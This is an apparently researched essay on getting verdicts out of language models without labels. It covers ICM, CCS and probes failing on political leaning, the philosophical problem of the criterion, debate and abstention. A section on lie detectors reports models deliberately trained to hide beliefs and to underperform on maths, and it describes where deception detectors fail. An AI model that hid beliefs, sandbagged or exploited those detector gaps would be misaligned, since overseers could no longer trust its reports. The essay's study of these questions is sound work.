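The blog posts give the best evidence that a label-free method can do better than human judges. Five people who tried the task were right 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model with ICM's labels. The correct answers came from what the bloggers had stated about themselves, so they were an independent check. Still, the five weren't experts, and the language model had probably learned from many blogs.

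Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained one reward model on ICM's labels and another on high-quality human labels, and trained an assistant with each. The two assistants got similar scores on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a third reward model, so they measure what that classifier had learned to score highly rather than correctness.

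### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not do. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one poem per pair mentions it. That poem always counted as the better one, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

This failure is reasonable, since no method could learn a private taste that appears nowhere in the prompt or the labels. But it also shows that ICM finds a concept that the model already has and that fits the question. Many contested words work like "better" in this example. If someone asks ICM which posts are hateful, it may find a coherent standard of hatefulness, but it can't choose between rival standards unless the model already favours one of them.

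Another experiment suggests that ICM recovers the model's opinion. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels as accurate as ICM's but with randomly scattered mistakes. Llama models did substantially better when prompted with ICM's labels than with the second set. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, agree with the model's own understanding of the task. Such an opinion can be more accurate than human judgement, as with the blog posts, but only where the model's understanding is accurate.

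Most of the misconceptions ended up labelled "false", which seems to count against the worry that coherent labels will simply reproduce popular beliefs. However, many websites correct these well-known misconceptions, so a model could have learned from those corrections that they are false. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues argue in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the test also leaked information from the answer key. Each question comes with several possible answers, and the consistency rule used the answer key to decide which of them had to share a label. If the model easily recognises one answer as false, the rule forces the correct label on the others too.

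Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM's results using the published code and settings that Wen's team confirmed. On the chatbot replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but a person without an answer key can't tell where the peak is. Other researchers told Shrivastava's team of similar problems.

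They also found that much simpler methods come close to ICM. In one, called bootstrapping, the model labels some examples without help, then labels again with those labels in its prompt, and the process repeats. Two rounds were usually enough. On the maths problems and chatbot replies, even training a model on its own first guesses, after removing contradictions, almost matched training on a small set of correct labels. So matching correct labels on these tests is less impressive than it sounds. When Shrivastava and colleagues used over ten times as many examples, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the label-free methods improved less, usually not at all, or collapsed.

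The result on the blog posts also became less striking. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% by asking the model directly, ten points more than Wen's team had, and about 78% by giving it many correct labels. The difference between the teams may come partly from how they formatted their prompts. The model still beat the five people by a wide margin with little help.

### Stress tests with a more salient feature

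Most of these tests were easier than contested cases. About half the examples were true and half false, every question had an answer, and no feature was more salient than the one the researchers wanted. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time, using Llama 3.1 models. They tested CCS, PCA, bootstrapping, direct questions and a probe trained on easy labelled statements. They did not test ICM, but bootstrapping is a similar method that takes less compute.

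In the first test, a model chose between a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, picked at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the researchers added extra exclamation marks and question marks to one solution, and less than two when they changed its tense. The researchers think the professor's answer lowered accuracy most because agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

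The professor was artificial, but the next test used real political statements from the LIAR dataset, which PolitiFact had rated. Each statement was also labelled for its political leaning, which was unrelated to whether it was true. The prompt asked plainly whether the statement was factually correct. Every method except one, which combined many PCA probes, matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The probe trained on easy labelled statements failed too, so having a few correct labels from elsewhere wasn't enough.

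This test bears most directly on contested claims because the disputed feature, political leaning, divides people. A label-free verdict on a senator's claim about immigration might depend mostly on whether the claim sounds left-wing or right-wing. The methods did well when the researchers asked about political leaning instead. Online comments gave a similar result. When the researchers asked which comments were sexually explicit, almost every method sorted them by toxicity at least as well as by explicitness.

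A second test varied the share of true or safe examples in the training data, which matters because nobody knows in advance what share of a set of disputed claims is true. One dataset contained sequences of computer commands, some harmless and some that downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or all of the unlabelled training examples were harmless, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained instead on easy labelled statements reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did worse when every training solution was right, but about as well or better when every one was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

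### Confident verdicts on political questions

The third test mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no agreed answer, such as the claim that the law should treat gun ownership as fundamental to personal liberty. A good discriminator should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones, and middling scores to the political claims.

Canavan and colleagues measured this as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from variation among the maths scores, with maths and political claims equally common. If the maths scores are spread out and every political score is in the middle, the share is 100%. If both kinds have the same spread and the same average, it is 50%. Every label-free method, and the probe trained on easy labels, scored below 60%. Some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths claims, so they were good at telling true from false there, but they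 scored political claims with about the same confidence.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that some methods learned to separate maths from politics, the most salient difference in the data, instead of true from false. Bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Verdicts like these are worse than no answer, because a reader would have no reason to trust them less than the verdicts on arithmetic. Bootstrapping sorted the claims by political camp. Even a moral realist who thinks some political claims are correct has reason to doubt that the method found them, because one camp is unlikely to be right about everything. A probe trained on correct labels did better when the researchers gave it a target of 0.5 for each political claim. The model's activations can therefore support a cautious verdict, but someone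 first has to tell the probe which claims are contested.

The researchers acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic. A more varied set of questions might have been less misleading. The researchers also did not test any method that retrains the whole language model.

### Partial remedies

Truth may be one of a model's salient features without being the most salient, so Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes, some with random directions and some from PCA, in the hope that several would track truth. One method gave each probe a positive or negative vote depending on whether it mostly agreed with the probes already in the group. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on easy labelled statements. They also trained a probe on the CCS loss and easy labels together, so that the labels could rule out features such as political leaning.

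These sometimes beat the older methods, but none did so reliably. Groups of PCA probes did not mistakenly pick up political leaning on the LIAR statements, but they did pick up toxicity on the comments. Canavan and colleagues also tried a 2024 method called Cluster-Norm, which sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average separately. This should remove a planted feature along with the differences between the clusters, but it made no appreciable difference to the problem of the professor's opinion.

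Even when a method combines easy labels with unlabelled contested cases, nobody can check whether it has worked on the contested ones. The researchers warn that a method might fail unnoticed until it causes a catastrophe.

### When coherence helps

Coherence sometimes recovers correct answers and sometimes recovers an opinion, such as one about guns, so it would help to know in advance which to expect. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives them. This joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

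In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both their burgers and their chips. The other 70% never use mayonnaise. They split evenly between mustard and another sauce on burgers and, independently, between ketchup and another sauce on chips. Someone who considers each food separately would guess mustard for burgers and ketchup for chips, at 35% each, over mayonnaise at 30%. But only 17.5% of people make both of those choices, so the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both.

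So coherence can correct answers that look best when judged one at a time. Qiu and colleagues proved a lower limit on how accurate the chosen answers will be in the worst case, when a few correct labels are also available. This guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generated the correct answers. They argue that a model trained on a huge amount of text is the best available approximation to that process, so its measure of coherence is the best one to use. They note that another method might still do better in ordinary cases, and they haven't compared coherence directly with other methods.

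Qiu and colleagues argue that the search is unlikely to end up with a conspiracy theory, even a very coherent one. The model's training already makes most such theories improbable, they say, because the theories contradict so much else that people have written. They add that false ideologies usually turn out to be inconsistent with something, as the defence of slavery was with the idea of universal human rights.

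The appeal to coherence works better for facts than for values. Someone who claims the moon landings were faked has to explain away a lot of physics and thousands of documents. A defender of slavery could restore consistency by denying that rights were universal, and many did. The theory behind the method also has a problem, because it counts an answer as accurate if it matches one drawn from the process that generated the data. For school maths, that process is mostly people writing down correct solutions. For geology in 1950, it was mostly geologists rejecting Wegener, so his theory would have been inconsistent with what a model trained on their work had learned. On this account, coherence recovers a kind of opinion that the model has absorbed from its sources, and that opinion is true if the sources mostly were.

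In small experiments, Qiu and colleagues had a model with one billion parameters repeatedly answer 100 school maths problems, each time with its other current answers in the prompt. In the best version, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy peaked about halfway through each run, at 45.9% on average. They suspect that it stopped improving because a prompt has limited room and the examples in it can teach a model only so much. They also warn that many rounds may push coherence too far, and suggest stopping once accuracy starts to fall, which requires some way to measure accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues had the same problem with ICM.

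In another experiment, a tiny model scored GPT-5's solutions to hard applied maths problems, some correct and others false but written to be convincing. When it judged solutions one at a time, it gave the false ones higher probabilities. When the researchers instead measured how much solutions to related problems raised each other's probabilities, the false ones scored lower. This method resembles peer prediction and has the same weakness, because falsehoods shared by a whole community often support each other, unlike those invented for separate problems.

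### Separating a judgement from its wording

A model's written answer can also depend on the wording of the question. A model may answer "yes" both when asked whether a solution is correct and when asked whether it is incorrect. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to find the model's underlying judgement.

They kept the question and proposed answer fixed and changed only the instruction, for example from "Answer Yes or No" to "Answer A for correct or B for incorrect". They then subtracted the model's activations under one instruction from those under the other. Since the question and answer are the same, any difference should come from the wording. Across many examples, the differences were concentrated in a few directions, typically eight, which the researchers call the expression subspace. Finding these directions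 doesn't require labels showing which answers are correct.

An example with two activations shows why it helps to remove the directions in which activations differ between a question and its negation. Suppose a right answer has activations (1, 1) under the ordinary question and (1, −3) under the negated one, while a wrong answer has (−1, −1) and (−1, 3). A probe that adds the two numbers scores the right answer 2 and the wrong one −2 under the ordinary question, but the scores swap under the negated question. Only the second number differs between the questions, so a probe that ignores it scores the right answer 1 and the wrong one −1 under both.

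The results were similar with real models. A probe fitted to the question of whether an answer is correct had an AUROC of 0.815, which fell to 0.650 when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect. Removing the expression subspace raised it to 0.802. For judging whether a reply is safe, the same step raised the AUROC from 0.480 to 0.891. The researchers found each task's directions without using the negated version of its question, so the gains didn't come from memorising that change.

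The title's "label-free" describes only the search for those directions. Jang and colleagues fitted the probe to correct labels, so these figures don't show that truth can be found without labels. In a separate experiment, they fitted the probe to the model's own "yes" and "no" answers to the original question. They then tested it on cases where the model had contradicted itself when the question was negated. Using the activations from the negated question, the probe predicted the model's original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953.

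Without correct labels, the method recovers the model's opinion, and does so more reliably than asking the model directly. This is useful for some disputes. If a model calls the doctor's lie to the widower wrong under one wording and acceptable under another, an engineer could use the method to investigate whether the model's judgement had changed or only its way of answering. Jang and colleagues haven't tried this on moral dilemmas. They tested the method on correct answers, logical entailment and safety, with verdicts of a word or a short sentence and models of at most 32 billion parameters.

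## Testing a discriminator where no answer key exists

Researchers could measure how well their label-free methods worked only because they had answer keys, which they hid from the methods until scoring. Someone who wants to know whether a post is hateful or how a pandemic began has no answer key, so they need some other reason to trust a discriminator. Philosophers have argued for about 1,800 years over whether such a reason can exist.

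### The problem of the criterion

Sextus Empiricus probably lived in the second or third century CE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, he belonged to a school of sceptics who met every argument with an equally good opposing one and so suspended judgement. He pointed out that people who disagree about what is true need a criterion to settle the matter, but they disagree about the criterion too. To choose between criteria, they must already know which beliefs are true.

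Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, illustrates the difficulty by comparing sorting beliefs to sorting apples. We can easily sort good apples from bad ones because we know how a good apple looks and tastes, but we need a method to sort beliefs. Some methods are bad, so we have to sort the methods as well. If we defend science and common sense by saying that they produce good beliefs, a sceptic will ask how we recognised the good beliefs, and why we needed a method if we could already recognise them.

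Chisholm saw two alternatives to scepticism. "Methodists" start from a criterion and use it to judge particular beliefs. John Locke, for example, accepted only beliefs that came from the senses in the right way. Chisholm thought this starting point was arbitrary and also ruled out things we do know, since David Hume followed it to the conclusion that we can't know whether physical objects exist. "Particularists" start from things they plainly know, such as that this is a hand, and work out criteria from those. (Dancy's particularism about morality is a different view.) Chisholm was a particularist, but he admitted that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question".

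In Chisholm's terms, an engineer who fits a probe to statements everyone accepts is a particularist, and a website that trusts whatever both political camps rate as helpful is a methodist. A determined opponent can reject either starting point. Particularism works well for claims like "I have hands" because nobody seriously doubts them. But two moderators who start from different lists of obviously hateful posts will end up with different criteria, and each will find that their own performs very well.

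Coherentists start with both kinds of belief and adjust each to fit the other. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, and also that a doctor was right to tell a widower, falsely, that his wife had not suffered, has to give up or qualify one of these beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains that this too seems to beg the question against the sceptic, who denies that we are entitled to any of the starting beliefs. A later version starts only from what seems true, without assuming that it is, but then has to rely on its own method to show that the method is good. Even if we set the sceptic aside, two people in a contested case can each make their beliefs consistent and still disagree, since one may keep the rule against lying and condemn the doctor while the other approves of what the doctor did and adds an exception to the rule.

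In a comment on Worley's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), Abram Demski argued that the puzzle combines several questions, and that the sceptical one is only a problem for people who demand certainty rather than probabilities. This helps with most beliefs, since someone can give a high probability to what they see without proving that their eyes are reliable. But if two people start with different probabilities that a group of judges leans towards the truth, the judges' votes alone won't make them agree.

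### When a test cannot fail

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, described how checking a source of belief can mean relying on that same source. Suppose you believe you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. If I check by looking, I am relying on sight to show that sight is reliable. A photograph doesn't help, because somebody has to look at it. Alston called a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source, and he thought that memory and reasoning were probably basic too.

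The argument doesn't list its conclusion among its premises, so it isn't circular in the simplest way. Alston even held that it can justify its conclusion if the source really is reliable. But he saw that a believer in crystal balls could say the same. If crystal balls are reliable, a gazer can use one to confirm that its past answers were correct.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge works. She looks at it, sees "F", and infers both that the gauge shows "F" and that the tank is full. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge has been right every time. A gauge stuck on "F" would have produced the same record, so the record is no evidence that the gauge works.

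Scoring a language model against its own verdicts is circular, like Roxanne's check of her gas gauge against its own readings. Scoring it against another model is a little better, but models often make the same mistakes. Some circular tests are still useful because a discriminator can fail them. If a model calls a solution correct under one wording and incorrect under another, we know without an answer key that at least one of its verdicts is wrong. Passing shows much less, since a model can be consistently wrong.

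### Who can recognise a moral expert?

Moral experts face a version of this difficulty that philosophers call the credentials problem. To check an adviser's credentials, a person must be able to tell whether the adviser's answers to hard moral questions are correct, and anyone who can do that has little need of the adviser.

Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that we can recognise a good weather forecaster because everyone can see whether it rained, but that we can't identify the experts on controversial moral questions because we have no independent check on their answers. Her standard for such a check is strict, because there must also be no significant controversy about whether it is one. She concluded that our controversial moral beliefs don't amount to knowledge.

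Jason Decker and Daniel Groll replied that the argument proves too much. Some pastors believe that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils to make it look older. They don't accept fossils as a check on biologists, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody knows the Earth is old. Decker and Groll also used the Monty Hall puzzle. Marilyn vos Savant, the columnist who published the right answer, seems to have known it was right while people with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to say it was wrong.

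Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, defends McGrath by adding exceptions. One lets us prefer a theory that needs fewer new kinds of thing, other things being equal. Almost everyone accepts this principle, including the religious philosophers William of Ockham and Thomas Aquinas, and it counts against the theory that the fossils were planted. Other exceptions concern arguments that the opposing side hasn't answered and explanations of why it went wrong. These exceptions seem to handle the fossils well, but they don't settle most moral disputes. In the dispute about merciful lies, for example, neither side needs new kinds of thing, and both sides have arguments.

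Another reply is that people can observe the consequences of moral advice. If the lives of those who follow an adviser usually improve, and nothing else important has changed, the advice was probably good, and seeing this takes only elementary moral reasoning. This test could work for advice about how to treat one's children or end a feud. It works less well when people disagree about what counts as an improvement or whose lives count, as they do over eating meat.

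*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* helps to identify possible uses for a moral discriminator. It describes cases, mostly from McGrath's later work, in which nobody minds relying on someone else. A man who wants to give to the charity that saves the most lives per dollar can ask a friend who knows the figures. A teacher who is angry with a disruptive student can ask a colleague to suggest a fair grade. But it seems odd to rely only on an expert's word that eating meat is permissible. A program could supply facts or correct for a person's anger, and in many cases people could check that it had done so, but they would have much less reason to adopt its answer on whether eating meat is permissible.

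### Lie detectors for language models

Researchers ran into the same circular problem when they tried to build lie detectors for language models. The field usually defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so scoring a detector requires an answer key for what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might only have learned to say it.

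Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If they didn't hold those beliefs, some earlier detectors may have seemed to miss lies only because the models weren't lying.

The three researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, then trained 13 models from two versions of Qwen, an open model with 27 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some were trained to believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing it. Others were trained to do badly on maths questions in English. The researchers kept only answers in which the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery"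 into French, where one model trained to believe its user was a woman chose the feminine endings. The models from the newer Qwen showed the trained belief about gender in 78% of such tests, and those from the older one in 60%.

Three of the detectors use a model's activations or the probabilities of its answers. The Apollo probe, named after the research group that developed it, uses the activations during the suspect statement. The "Did-You-Lie" probe uses the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?". The last detector asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table compares the detectors' scores on ordinary models prompted to lie with their scores on the specially trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

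| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times in four, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance because its threshold was in the wrong place. The researchers had set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests, and finding the right threshold for a new kind of lie requires examples of such lies. The probe's developers had earlier reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the published code set the threshold, and when they corrected it, the share of lies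 caught fell to 73.2%.

A fourth detector, the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It read each model's reasoning as well as its answer. But the researchers had used that same reasoning to decide which answers were lies, so the test included only lies that the reasoning revealed, the kind this detector was best placed to catch. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this problem and explain why it is hard to avoid. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so any test with verified beliefs contains only lies that some method can detect.

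The trained models might also differ from models that learn to deceive without anyone intending it, and all 13 came from two closely related models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other tools. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on prompted lies when the model was more capable.

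### Disputes that evidence later settled

Nobody can score a discriminator on an open dispute, so one substitute is to score it on disputes that used to be open. The quarrel over the Monty Hall problem died down after *Parade*, the magazine that ran vos Savant's column, collected results from about 1,000 experiments in schools. A discriminator that had backed her answer before then would deserve some credit.

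In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues ran a test of this type by letting researchers bet on whether 41 published psychology findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. The betting prices pointed to the right result 71% of the time, compared with 58% for a survey of the same researchers. Nobody knew the answers when they bet, so they could not have copied them, as a language model tested on old disputes might.

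This test has much the same limit as Cooney's models. It can include only disputes that some method was able to settle, and the evidence may be thinner or more misleading in the disputes that remain open. It rarely includes moral disputes, since even when people changed their minds about slavery, no measurement had settled the question.

### Abstaining

A discriminator can also decline to answer, and in 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when it should. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong verdict, 1 for no verdict and 0 for a right one. If the chance of being right is p, the average penalty for answering is 10 × (1 − p), which is less than 1 only when p is above 0.9. The discriminator should therefore answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

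Suppose a program is right on 95% of 800 clear claims and 55% of 200 contested ones, and is penalized 10 points for each mistake and 1 point for each claim it leaves undecided. If it answers everything, it makes 40 + 90 = 130 mistakes, for a penalty of 1,300 points. If it abstains on the contested claims, it makes 40 mistakes and leaves 200 claims undecided, for a penalty of 600 points.

This requires predicting which claims the program is likely to get wrong. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a program on one collection of questions and tested it on a mixture of that collection and five unfamiliar ones. When the program's own confidence determined which questions it answered, it could answer 48% of them with 80% accuracy. A second program, trained on the first one's mistakes on some unfamiliar questions, raised this to 56%. That is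 a useful improvement, but this kind of training requires an answer key for the unfamiliar questions.

Confidence is least reliable where judges share an error. A classifier trained on geologists' verdicts from 1950 would have assigned high confidence to the claim that continents don't move, so it would not have abstained. Some label-free methods assign about as much confidence to political opinions as to arithmetic. Abstaining also often has the same effect as a verdict. If a moderation program declines to judge a post, the post either stays up or comes down while somebody else decides.

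### Saying whose verdict it is

We can also train a discriminator to predict the verdict of particular people, as in jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022), and check the prediction by asking them.

The choice of jury can reverse the verdict. Suppose that 80% of people who often face harassment would call a joke toxic, as would 45% of everyone else. On juries of twelve with six members from each group, an average of 7.5 members would call it toxic, which is a majority. With one member from the first group and eleven from the second, the average falls to 5.75, short of a majority. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to choose juries for online comments, the practitioners chose diverse ones, whose verdicts differed from those of the usual method on 14% of comments.

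Two moderators who disagree about the joke will probably want different juries, so even an accurate prediction of a jury's verdict won't settle their argument. The prediction may also be inaccurate for a group if few of its members labelled the training data.

### Debate before a judge

People may also be able to judge an argument when they can't judge the claim directly. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who won. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may learn about evidence that neither would have volunteered alone.

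Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, against 60% without one. The stories contained the answers, and the debaters could quote passages that a program had checked against the text, but most public controversies have no such text.

Salman Rahman and colleagues studied something closer to a real dispute in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 or climate change and asked them to judge factual claims after either a debate between two AI advisers or a conversation with only one. Debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10%, depending on the subject. On COVID-19, the benefit was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics who had started out wrong.

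The sceptics' improvement matters because they are the people a fact-check is least likely to persuade. But debate helped people who already leaned towards the mainstream view more, so it could widen the gap between the two groups. Rahman and colleagues also had to treat one verdict on each claim as correct to report any of these figures. A sceptic who rejects the sources behind those verdicts could say that the debates only made people's views more conventional.

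In a debate about the doctor and the widower, one side might reveal that the widower had asked twice for the whole truth. A judge who hadn't known this might reasonably change her mind. But even after both sides have brought out every fact, a judge with different values could hear the same debate and choose the other side.
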